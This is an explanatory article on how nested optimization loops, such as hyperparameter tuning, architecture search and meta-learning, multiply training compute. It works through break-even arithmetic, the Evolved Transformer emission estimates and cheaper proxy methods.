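# Compute cost of nested optimization loops and the bitter lesson

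## Nested optimization loops and the bitter lesson

In a nested optimization loop, one optimization process, the outer loop, improves another, the inner loop. In machine learning, the inner loop usually trains a model. The outer loop changes how that training works, trains again and compares the results. Since every comparison needs at least one more training run, nesting multiplies the compute required. Researchers disagree about whether the extra compute is worthwhile, and they have drawn opposite advice from the same short essay, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

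### Training and what it costs

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets them step by step. At each step the computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error (the loss) and works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Then it moves every parameter a little the other way. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, a Google paper on automating this very step, write the simplest version as

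$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^t - \alpha \nabla \ell_t(\phi^t)$$

where $\phi^t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\ell_t$ for the loss on that batch and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Training does not change $\alpha$. Somebody has to choose it beforehand, and the name for a setting of this kind is a hyperparameter.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that all this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (Totals run so high that Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) lists them in petaFLOP, units of 10¹⁵.) Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research institute's database of AI models, has a handy rule for counting them. Running one example forward through a network takes about two FLOP per connection, a multiplication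 and an addition. The backward pass, which yields the gradient, takes twice as much again. For a standard language model that makes

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

where the examples are tokens (words or pieces of words) and an epoch is one pass over the data. Take a small language model with 100 million parameters and a single pass over 2 billion tokens. Its training costs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the original Transformer, the ancestor of today's language models, at about 7 × 10¹⁸.

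Papers often report chip time instead. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day, so four GPUs running for five days use 20 GPU-days, the example in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A TPU-month is one of Google's own AI chips running for a month. The drawback of chip time is that chips get faster, so 20 GPU-days today represent more arithmetic than they did a decade ago. Multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and its utilization gives FLOP. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run actually reaches, typically 30–50% for large distributed runs. Epoch AI estimates that iGPT-L, an image model that took roughly 2,500 V100-days, used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30%. On the same assumptions, the small language model above would take one V100 about nine hours.

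These figures are rough. Even the estimates that Epoch AI marks as "confident" can be off by a factor of three in either direction. The more important limitation for nested loops is that the figures conventionally count only the training of a system's final version, so they exclude the compute an outer loop used on anything it tried and discarded.

### One loop inside another

Suppose nobody knows a good learning rate for the small language model. The standard remedy is to try several. When Metz and colleagues tuned ordinary optimizers as a baseline for their own, they tried 15 learning rates for each, spaced at half powers of ten, which covers seven orders of magnitude. Applied to the small model, the recipe goes:

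1. Take the next learning rate on the list.
2. Train the network from scratch with it.
3. Measure the error on examples that the network did not see in training.
4. Repeat until the list runs out, then keep the learning rate with the lowest error.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and each pass through it is an inner run. The other steps make up the outer loop. The outer loop's own arithmetic is trivial here, so nearly all the compute goes into the 15 inner runs, which use 15 × 1.2 × 10¹⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That total is the search cost, and fourteen fifteenths of it went into networks that nobody will use.

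Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, gave the scheme a general form. Both hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning (learning how to learn) come down, in their phrase, to "nesting two search problems". With a unique best answer to the inner problem, the form is

$$\min_{\lambda} E(w_\lambda, \lambda), \qquad w_\lambda = \arg\min_{u} L_\lambda(u)$$

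Here $\lambda$ is whatever the outer loop controls. $L_\lambda$ is the inner objective, normally the error on the training data, and $w_\lambda$ is the set of parameters that minimizes it. $E$ is the outer objective, normally the error on separate validation data. The separation matters in one of the paper's examples, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameter values. An outer loop that minimized training error would always set $\lambda$ to zero, because any penalty makes the fit to the training data worse.

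Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for neural networks, so Franceschi and colleagues instead use the result of a fixed number of training steps. This lets $\lambda$ include features of the training procedure itself, such as the step size, as in the learning-rate example.

Tuning searches for a $\lambda$ that gives a good trained network, whereas meta-learning trains inner models to find a $\lambda$ that works on new tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the inner loop as learning from the examples of one task and the outer loop as learning from a set of tasks. Somebody who tunes a learning rate keeps one of the 15 networks, but somebody who meta-learns may keep none of the inner models. Later use of $\lambda$ then has to justify all the compute used for the search.

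An outer loop can work on much more than a learning rate:

- It can set hyperparameters, from the few dozen that random search can manage to, with gradient-based methods, the entire weight vector of a network layer.
- It can change the architecture, the way a network's parts connect, which is the business of neural architecture search (NAS), or "the process of automating architecture engineering", as Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define it.
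- It can replace the update rule, as Metz and colleagues did when they put a small neural network, a learned optimizer, in the place of the formula above and let an outer loop set that network's own parameters (meta-training).
- It can rewrite the training code, the program that carries out the inner run, a job that researchers now hand to language models.

Nesting can go beyond two levels. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2021) uses three. In the innermost loop, a network sees two binary stimuli in sequence and answers with a 0 or a 1. In the middle loop, it goes through 400 such trials of one task and adjusts its own connections after each, according to the reward. In the outermost loop, an evolutionary algorithm modifies the innate wiring that governs those adjustments. The evolved networks could learn a task that evolution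 had never shown them, but they failed when Miconi switched off the self-adjustment. Because the loops are nested, their compute requirements multiply. Each trial takes 50 time steps, each generation has 500 candidate networks, and evolution ran for 1,000 generations, so one experiment simulates 10 billion time steps of a 70-neuron network.

### Sutton's essay

In an essay dated 13 March 2019, the computer scientist Sutton argues that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. In his account, they outperform methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge of the problem, such as how chess masters think, what the human vocal tract can do, or what the edges of an object look like.

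Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has kept falling exponentially, a generalized form of Moore's law. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he finds that built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off and the breakthrough came from the opposing approach of scaling computation. He allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he thinks, time spent on one is taken from the other, and hand-built knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using compute.

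In "The Bitter Lesson," Rich Sutton writes that search and learning are two classes of method that seem to scale without limit. Search means working through large numbers of possibilities, as a chess program does when it looks many moves ahead. Learning includes learning by self-play.

The essay concludes that researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetries, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. They should instead build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". Good approximations to the world are essential, but "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us".

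Sutton does not define "meta-methods". Ordinary training of a large network fits his description, since it finds contents that no person put there, and so does an outer loop that discovers how to train the network. All his cases compare a method heavy in human knowledge with one heavy in compute, so none addresses the choice between two compute-heavy methods, such as whether to spend a budget on an outer loop or on a bigger inner run.

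### Two readings of the lesson

On one reading, the bitter lesson favours nested loops because the outer loop is itself a general method that uses compute. The fullest statement of this view is Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), written within months of Sutton's essay. Clune starts from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed features by hand and let an algorithm learn how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute to learn the whole system, and it worked better. Clune expects learned architectures, learning algorithms and even training environments to replace hand-designed ones in the same way, and he cites Sutton for the point that simple algorithms able to use massive compute tend to win in the long run. Miconi describes this as pushing Sutton's argument further. Metz and colleagues present their learned optimizer similarly,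 noting that deep learning replaced hand-designed features but people still train the networks with hand-designed optimizers.

Clune acknowledges that meta-learning requires a lot of compute, which limits how complex the tasks can be, how long they can last and how many outer steps are feasible. He responds that backpropagation in deep networks was also computationally demanding in 2010. This applies Sutton's economic argument to meta-learning and, like the original, is vague about dates. In his notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Clune expects the hand-engineered path to produce the better systems in the near to middle term.

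The argument for the train-bigger reading is that compute used in an outer loop could instead have gone into a larger run of a simple design. In the learning-rate example, the search used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train, once, a model with nearly four times the parameters on nearly four times the text. On this view, an elaborate outer loop is a clever complication of the sort that scale tends to make irrelevant, and the plain inner run is the real general method. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI's strategy as a bet that simple algorithms on large, simple architectures would "meta-learn their way to powerful capabilities" with scale. If that is right, the benefits of learning to learn can emerge inside one big run, without a separate outer loop.

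Metz and colleagues, who were building an outer loop, acknowledge a version of the problem. A larger learned optimizer may need fewer steps but more arithmetic per step, and a simpler hand-designed one could use that extra compute to train longer or tune more carefully. They also acknowledge that meta-training an optimizer for a single task takes too much compute to be worthwhile for most applications. Their own meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, which is more than 330 years on a single chip. That much compute makes sense only if the optimizer is used in a great many later training runs, so much of the justification depends on *VeLO*'s claim to work on new kinds of task, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out.

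Neither reading holds up in its pure form. Take the train-bigger reading at its word and nobody would ever tune anything, but hand-designed optimizers, according to Metz and colleagues, are typically ineffective on a new task without tuning. A model four times the size with a bad learning rate may simply be a worse model. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), on efficient model design, rejects more generally the idea that Sutton's lesson makes scaling sufficient. The pro-loop reading has a different weakness. Outer loops contain human knowledge as well, because somebody has to decide what they may search over. Elsken and colleagues note that prior knowledge about which architectures suit a task can shrink the search space and simplify the search. By Sutton's standard, a search inside a space that experts have narrowed down is a hybrid. (So is a plain Transformer with a standard optimizer, since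 people designed both.)

The train-bigger reading compares two uses of a fixed compute budget today, while the pro-loop reading assumes that budgets keep growing, so a search that needs too much compute now becomes routine later. Both could be true if outer loops are the worse use of compute at small budgets and the better use at large ones. The reverse could also happen if the designs that do best in small runs stop doing best in large ones, so that the search has to start again at each new scale. Sutton's text cannot settle this, because the answer depends on measurements of how much compute the search uses, how much each later run saves, and how many later runs there are.

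Two factual questions remain. The first is whether scaling up simple general methods has repeatedly beaten the designs that search or meta-learning found. The second is at what compute budgets improvement loops produce enough gains to justify the compute they use and speed up AI progress.

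## How an outer loop multiplies cost, and when the cost is recovered

Let $N$ be the number of candidates an outer loop tries, $k$ the number of times it trains each one, and $c$ the compute of one inner run. Leaving aside the outer loop's own arithmetic, the search cost is

$$M = N \times k \times c$$

For the 15 learning rates, $N$ was 15 and $k$ was 1. People tend to forget the factor $k$. Runs of the same design from different random starting values end with slightly different scores, so comparing two designs on one run each can pick the wrong one. If repeat runs of a design have standard deviation $\sigma$, the measured difference between two designs, each run $k$ times, has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. For a real difference $d$ to equal two standard errors, $k$ must be about $8\sigma^2/d^2$.

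So, Liang and Le (2019), in *The Evolved Transformer*, give figures that show how much this can matter. They ran an architecture search at Google for a better translation network. At the size they searched, their design beat the plain Transformer on English-German by 0.2 points of BLEU (a score for how closely a translation matches a human one), with a spread of 0.2 between runs. Establishing that gap takes about eight repeats per design. On perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better, the gap was 0.21 and the spread at most 0.03. One run is plenty. The team scored its candidates on perplexity because it was the less noisy measure. (Rivals near the top of a search differ by much less than this, so it is an easy case.)

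Each further level of nesting multiplies the compute again. If every candidate architecture needs its own learning rate, the 15-run search goes inside the architecture search and $M$ becomes $N \times 15 \times k \times c$. An outer loop can also improve the search method itself, and So and colleagues ran a small one by hand. Before their main search, they compared six search methods, running each three times with up to 446 million training steps per search, for a total of up to about 8 billion steps. The main search took 979 million steps, so choosing the search method took up to roughly eight times as many steps as the search itself.

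A person can also be the outer loop. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of one of their own projects, a system that labels the grammatical structure of sentences. Training the final model once takes 120 GPU-hours. Over about six months, the project ran 123 small hyperparameter grid searches, totaling 4,789 jobs and 239,942 GPU-hours, or about 2,000 times the compute needed to train the final model once. The project won an award but was otherwise ordinary research. A comparison between automated search and hand design should therefore include the compute used in hand design.

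### The break-even rule

Suppose a searched design saves a fraction $s$ of the compute of each downstream run, where such a run would have cost $C$ with the old design, and people go on to make $n$ of them. The search pays for itself when

$$n \times s \times C > M$$

Dividing by $s$ gives the break-even point, $nC = M/s$. At this amount of downstream training, measured at the old design's cost, the savings equal the search cost.

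If a search tries 1,000 candidates with one inner run each, and each inner run uses 1% of the compute of a final run, the search uses as much compute as 10 final runs. If the winner saves 5% of the compute in each downstream run, the search breaks even after 200 of them. A company that trains one very large model a year would need 200 years. If each inner run instead used 0.01% of a final run's compute, the whole search would use a tenth of a final run's compute, and two downstream runs would recover it.

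The design is no better in the second case, and only the ratio of $c$ to $C$ has changed. That ratio falls if searchers make the inner runs smaller or if everybody else makes the final runs bigger. If the final runs grow a hundredfold while the search stays the same, the number of downstream runs needed to recover the search compute drops from 200 to 2. This illustrates the pro-loop reading of the bitter lesson, which depends on the search staying small. A search that has to run at full scale, with $c = C$, uses as much compute as 1,000 final runs and needs 20,000 downstream runs to recover it at the same 5% saving.

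The rule also doesn't specify whose runs count towards $n$. A published design can save compute for thousands of other people, even if the people who found it never recover the compute they spent on the search. A company that keeps the design to itself can count only its own runs. In both cases, $n$ stops growing once somebody finds a better design.

### Failed transfer, and the larger model instead

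The rule so far assumes that the saving seen in small runs holds in large ones. If it holds only with probability $p$, and users drop the design without wasting compute when it fails, the condition becomes $n \times p \times s \times C > M$. At $p = 0.25$, the two examples need 800 and 8 downstream runs.

But checking whether a design has failed usually takes compute too. Suppose it takes one full-size run. The larger search goes from 10 final runs to 11, which hardly matters, but the smaller one goes from 0.1 to 1.1, and its break-even point rises from 2 downstream runs to 22 even if the design is certain to work. Once the inner runs are very small, most of the compute goes to checking. Skipping the check is worse. If a design is equally likely to save 5% or waste 5%, its expected saving is zero, and no number of downstream runs can be expected to recover the compute spent on the search.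 The probability $p$ that the design works probably also falls as the inner runs shrink, so the choice of proxy carries its own risk.

There is also the other thing $M$ could buy, which is simply more training. A saving of $s$ is worth the same as a budget of $C/(1-s)$ with the old design. If the search compute would otherwise go in equal shares to the $n$ downstream runs, the search wins when

$$n \times \frac{s}{1-s} \times C > M$$

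For a 5% saving and a search that uses as much compute as 10 final runs, that means 190 runs instead of 200, so this version of the train-bigger alternative barely changes the answer.

The result changes a great deal if all of $M$ goes into one larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) fitted the loss of language models as a fixed floor plus one term that shrinks with parameters and another that shrinks with data. If model and data grow together in the best proportion, the fitted exponents imply that the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls as compute to the power of about −0.15. Suppose a search uses as much compute as 10 final runs. Putting that compute into the final run instead gives it 11 times the compute and about 31% less reducible loss. A search that finds a 5% saving, reinvested in longer training,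 lowers reducible loss by only about 0.8%, though it does so for every model that uses the design. To beat the larger run on a single model, the search would have to find a design that saves 91% of the compute.

The choice between the big run and the search depends on what people want the models for. The big run is usually better for someone who wants the most capable system possible this year, unless the search takes very little compute by comparison. Someone who will train hundreds of models of a similar size should seriously consider the search.

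### Two estimates of one search

Few searches have public cost figures detailed enough to use in the rule. The best-known figures are for the Evolved Transformer, mostly because the first attempt to calculate them was badly wrong.

So and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of 100 architectures. It picks a good one, changes some of its parts at random, trains the result and replaces a weak member with it. The search went through 15,000 candidates. A full training run at the search size takes 300,000 steps, or 10 hours on one TPU v2 chip, but the algorithm stopped unpromising candidates early, so most got less than a full run. The search took 979 million steps in total, equal to about 3,260 full runs, or roughly 32,600 chip-hours. The team then trained the best 20 candidates in full, which added less than 1%, and kept the best one.

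Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's machines, so they used published papers to estimate the resulting emissions. They assumed that each of the 979 million steps ran at the speed of the "big" version of the Transformer on eight P100 graphics processors, which gave 274,120 hours on the eight-processor machine. They multiplied this by the power draw they had measured, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and applied the average carbon intensity of American electricity. The result was 626,155 pounds of CO₂ equivalent (CO₂e, which expresses other greenhouse gases as amounts of carbon dioxide), or 284 tonnes. Their table compared this with the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel, of 126,000 pounds.

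Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the search's emissions from Google's own records in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The group included all three people who had run the search. Their figure is 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the earlier estimate.

| | Assumed in the 2019 estimate | What Google ran | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained in each inner run | "Big" Transformer | "Base" Transformer | 2.3× |
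| Tokens per training step | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8× |
| Processor | P100 | TPU v2 | 3.3× (work per unit of energy) |
| Datacentre overhead | 58% | 10% | 1.4× |
| Carbon per kWh | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | about 1× |
| **Search emissions** | **284 t** | **3.2 t** | **88×** |

The top two rows matter most for nested loops. Together they account for a factor of 18.7, and both are errors in $c$. Strubell and colleagues counted the steps correctly but overestimated the compute for each, because they assumed the inner runs trained full-size models when the search had used a smaller proxy. Patterson and colleagues concede that the details were scattered over several subsections of the original paper. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from hardware and buildings, not the search method.

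The cost table in the 2019 paper has two rows for the search. One lists 274,120 hours on the GPU machine at $0.9 million to $3.2 million, and the other lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU at $44,000 to $147,000. The GPU cost is more than 20 times the TPU cost for the same search, whereas the two costs differ by a factor of less than 2 for BERT, a language model in the same table. This mismatch was a clue that the GPU estimate was off. The TPU row had the compute about right, but nobody outside Google knew how much power a TPU drew, so only the GPU row got a carbon figure, which is the figure people repeated.

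According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson et al., 2022), later papers made the further error of mistaking the one-time cost of the search ($M$) for the cost of training the model ($C$). They reported that training an Evolved Transformer emits as much as five cars do over their lifetimes. Training the medium version actually takes 120 chip-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent.

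### The 15-to-1 return

Patterson and colleagues (2021) give only one example of emissions saved by reusing the search's result. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) used the Evolved Transformer for the best version of Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Training ran for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips and emitted 96.4 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training with the plain Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, which is about 15 times the 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search.

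That ratio depends almost entirely on the size of the downstream run. On the translation task, a plain Transformer takes 40 kWh to train and an Evolved Transformer of the same accuracy takes 30 kWh. The search used 7.5 MWh, so at a saving of 10 kWh per run, it takes 750 translation runs to break even. The 2022 paper's general claim that a search is a net environmental gain if people train the discovered model "more than a few times" is true of models the size of Meena, but wrong by a factor of hundreds for the task on which the search took place. It is more useful to express the break-even point as total training energy. At a 25% saving, it is 7.5/0.25 = 30 MWh of plain-Transformer training, over any number of runs. T5, a Google language model from 2019, used 86 MWh in one run.

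A second Google search, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), did better on this measure. It tried about 25,000 candidate programs at an average of 1.1 chip-hours each, and Patterson and colleagues put the energy at 6.2 MWh. In a standard setup with 500 million parameters, the resulting language model matched the original with 4.2 times less compute, a saving of 76%. If energy falls in step with compute, the break-even point is only about 8 MWh. The two searches used about the same amount of energy and differ mainly in the saving, $s$.

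If $M$, 7.5 MWh, had gone into training Meena instead, the run would have been about 3% longer. By the scaling law above, that would have lowered the reducible loss by half a percent. If the Evolved Transformer's advantage at that size was anything like the one reported in its paper, the search was the better use of the energy.

The 15 to 1 return is still quite doubtful, starting with the saving it assumes. If the plain model would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more than Meena's 96.4, the new design cut emissions by a third. The measured energy saving on translation was a quarter. A saving of a quarter on Meena would be about 32 tonnes, which lowers the return to 10 to 1.

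The ratio is calculated as if, without the search, Meena would have been a plain Transformer trained until it reached the same quality. Adiwardana and colleagues did train a large plain Transformer, which reached a perplexity of 10.7 after the same number of steps that took Meena to 10.2. This is decent evidence that the searched design still helped at more than ten times the size of the translation models, but it doesn't show that the search saved energy. Without the search, the team might have released the 10.7 version instead of training it longer, which would have produced no extra emissions. They might also have improved the Transformer by hand, since several parts that the search combined, such as gated linear units and the swish activation, were already in the literature and an engineer could have tried them one at a time. The proper baseline is the best design that people would have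 had without the search. Nobody can observe that design, but it was probably somewhat better than the 2017 Transformer.

The emissions figure is also incomplete, because the 3.2 tonnes cover the 979 million steps of the main search but not the 18 trial searches before it. Including the trials makes the search emissions about nine times higher, near 29 tonnes, and lowers the return to 1.7 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 with the lower saving. It is fair to charge only part of the trials' emissions to Meena, since the trials also taught the team a method of early stopping that they used again for Primer. Patterson and colleagues observe that papers rarely if ever report the full cost of developing a model, which rules out a fair comparison with hand-made designs.

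Estimates of savings and search overhead depend on the unit of measurement. The Evolved Transformer needs 36% fewer FLOP than the plain Transformer to reach the same translation accuracy, but it uses the chips less fully, so it saves only 25% of the energy on TPUs and about 9% of the training time on P100s. The 2022 paper puts the search's carbon emissions at 1,347 times those of one training run of the model it found, while the energy multiple is about 250. The carbon multiple is larger because the search figure uses the grid in Georgia, where the search ran, and the training figure uses Google's much cleaner supply in Iowa. A carbon ratio is therefore a poor proxy for compute, which is the scarce input for questions about AI progress.

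Both accounts also count only training. Patterson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, or running finished models for users. If training is 10% of a model's lifetime energy, a design that doubles training energy but cuts inference energy by a fifth still uses less energy overall. A complete version of the rule would add the inference savings to the left-hand side, where they could outweigh everything else for a popular product.

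Finally, Meena is only one reuse, and the searchers' own colleagues picked it because it went well. A fair assessment of architecture search as a policy would require dividing the savings from all searches by the compute they used, including searches whose winners nobody trained again. No such figure exists. The Evolved Transformer accounts do establish that a search can use a few percent of the compute of one large training run, which was not obvious in 2019. In that case, even a modest improvement in the large run saves at least as much compute as the search used.

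### Evolution as the outer loop

The most extreme multiplier in this literature comes from biology. An animal's lifetime of learning is one run of the inner loop, and natural selection, which shaped the brain's wiring and learning rules over many generations, is the outer loop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, on how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Two of the several biological quantities she used as reference points correspond to the inner loop alone and to both loops together.

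Her lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs while growing up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds (some thirty years), that is about 10²⁴ FLOP. Patterson and colleagues list the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Her evolution anchor adds up the brain activity of all the animals in the history of nervous systems. Most of them were tiny, so she assumes an average of around 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with a nervous system doing about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds the total is

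$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Dividing the evolution anchor by the lifetime anchor gives a multiplier of 10¹⁷. By the same measure, the Evolved Transformer search had a multiplier of about 3,000. If building a transformative system required repeating evolution's outer loop, no foreseeable budget would cover the compute. If researchers can get the result of that loop some other way, the compute required might be closer to that of a single lifetime. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only about a tenth of the weight in her overall forecast.

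The main objection to using 10¹⁷ as the compute multiplier for an outer loop is that evolution was a very inefficient search. It selected for reproduction, which intelligence is only one way to achieve, and most of the worms and insects in the sum belonged to lineages that did not lead to a human brain. It was also very repetitive. In the formula above, $k$ was astronomical, with countless near-identical animals testing near-identical wiring. Each test also provided very little information, since an animal's whole life affects the search through little more than how many descendants it left, while one step of gradient descent gives a direction for every parameter in the network.

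This makes 10⁴¹ look like a generous upper estimate, though not a strict ceiling. It counts only the computation in nervous systems and leaves out the animals' environment, whereas an AI project would have to simulate or otherwise supply one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another worry in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Such an estimate can only be made on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so evolution on Earth may have needed less computation than it usually would.

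The Google searches suggest how much of the multiplier a good starting point can remove. When So and colleagues started their searches from a population of Transformers, they reached a perplexity of 4.50, better than the plain Transformer's 4.75. When they started from random architectures on about the same budget, their best network reached only 5.23. In the more open-ended space of the Primer search, 78% of random programs of a Transformer's length broke down within five minutes of training. Biological evolution had to start from the equivalent of those random programs, but researchers today can start from a network that already works.

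## Making the inner runs cheaper, and what that risks

The search takes $N \times k \times c$ compute if the outer loop trains every candidate in full, but hardly anyone has enough compute for that. Instead, researchers train smaller models, stop most runs early, let all the candidates share one trained network, use calculus to learn more from each run, or predict results without running anything. Each of these methods replaces the measurement they want with one that takes less compute, which may change which candidate wins.

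### Smaller proxies

The most common proxy is a smaller model trained on less data. If parameters and data shrink in proportion, training compute falls with the square of model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

The usual procedure is to train every candidate at the small size, rank them, train the best $m$ in full and keep the winner. The search takes $Nkc + mC$ compute, where $c$ is now the compute of a small run. With 1,000 candidates at 34 million parameters and five finalists at 1 billion, the small runs together take about as much compute as one full run, so the whole search takes about as much as six.

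Searchers also use smaller networks and train them for less time. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Performance Estimation in Neural Architecture Search*, describe a typical image-recognition search in which each candidate has 8 layers and trains for 50 epochs, while the final network has 20 layers and trains for 600. Those two reductions alone cut the compute for each candidate about thirtyfold.

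### Stopping most runs early

A proxy can also be the first part of the full run. Successive halving, which Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, use as a building block, gives all candidates the same small budget, discards the worst half, and repeats with a larger budget until one remains. The cut need not be a half. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a schedule (a "bracket") that keeps a third each time, where a full run takes 81 units of compute:

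| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The bracket uses 405 units. Training all 81 candidates in full would use 6,561, about 16 times as many. If the survivors resume from their saved state instead of starting over, the bracket uses only 297 units, and full training would use about 22 times as many.

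However, 54 of the 81 candidates are dropped after about 1% of a full run. According to Li and colleagues, if two candidates will end with losses $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, their order is certain only once each one's loss is less than $(\nu_2 - \nu_1)/2$ from its final value. Candidates that learn slowly or finish with similar losses therefore need longer runs, and nobody knows in advance how much longer. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) notes that giving many candidates small budgets means stopping good ones too early, while giving a few candidates large budgets means wasting compute on poor ones.

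Hyperband hedges by running several brackets. With the numbers above there are five, ranging from the aggressive one in the table to one that trains five candidates in full. Together they start 143 candidates and use about 1,900 units. That is about a sixth of the compute needed to train all 143 in full, so the extra brackets give up a good part of the original saving. Li and colleagues found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster on a range of problems than popular Bayesian optimization methods, which use earlier results to choose each new candidate. The Evolved Transformer search, which gave 15,000 candidates the compute of 3,260 full runs, stopped weak candidates much less aggressively and reduced compute by a factor of under five.

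### One network for all candidates

Weight sharing removes most of the separate inner runs. Zheng and colleagues work with a standard search space in which a network repeats a small unit, the cell. A cell has 14 possible connections and each can carry one of 8 operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or nothing at all. This gives about 9 trillion cell designs, but only 14 × 8 = 112 distinct operations. The search goes:

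1. Build one large network that contains all 112 operations in each cell.
2. At each training step, switch on a randomly chosen candidate and update only the weights it uses. (Some versions instead run a weighted mixture of all the operations and learn the mixture.)
3. After training, score a candidate by switching off everything else and measuring its error on validation data.
4. Train the winner from scratch.

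Scoring a candidate takes a few forward passes and no training. If training the shared network takes as much compute as 10 ordinary runs, a search over 1,000 candidates takes the compute of slightly more than 10 runs instead of 1,000. Going to 10,000 candidates adds little, so the factor $N$ almost disappears from the total.

The drawback is that no candidate has its own weights. A convolution in the shared network has to work acceptably with every possible neighbouring operation, whereas in a finished network it would be trained only with the neighbours it has. A candidate may therefore score well because its operations work with many different neighbours or learn quickly, even if another candidate would be better after separate training. These searches usually shrink the shared network too, which adds the errors of an ordinary proxy.

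### Gradients through the inner run

All of these methods still try candidates and compare scores. An outer gradient would say directly how to change the outer parameters. For the learning rate $\alpha$ in the plain update rule, differentiating one step gives

$$\frac{d\phi^{t+1}}{d\alpha} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\phi^{t}}{d\alpha} - \nabla \ell_t(\phi^t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, its curvature. The last term is the direct effect of $\alpha$ on the current step. The first carries forward its effects on all earlier steps. Applying the rule over the whole run, in reverse order, gives the effect on the final loss for the compute of a few inner runs. That is no great bargain for one learning rate, but the compute hardly grows with the number of outer parameters, so an outer loop can adjust thousands of them at once.

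Memory is the first obstacle, because the reverse calculation needs the network's parameters as they stood at every step. For the small language model of 100 million parameters, one copy takes 0.4 gigabytes. If its 2 billion tokens come in batches of 500,000, there are 4,000 steps and the copies fill 1.6 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. Keeping only every 63rd copy and recalculating the others when needed reduces this to about 50 gigabytes, but requires roughly one extra inner run.

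The other obstacle is instability. The effect of an early step passes through thousands of factors of the form $I - \alpha H_t$. If these stretch some direction by 1% per step, 4,000 steps stretch it by a factor of about 10¹⁷, and if they shrink it by 1% per step, almost nothing remains. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, treats this as chaos and defines a predictability horizon, the inverse of the fastest growth rate, beyond which gradients become useless. At 1% growth per step, the horizon is 100 steps. Yom tested two ways of estimating the gradient on a chaotic system with two adjustable numbers and a known answer. As the simulated run lengthened, the estimate from differentiating through the run diverged, while an estimate from small random changes converged to the correct value.

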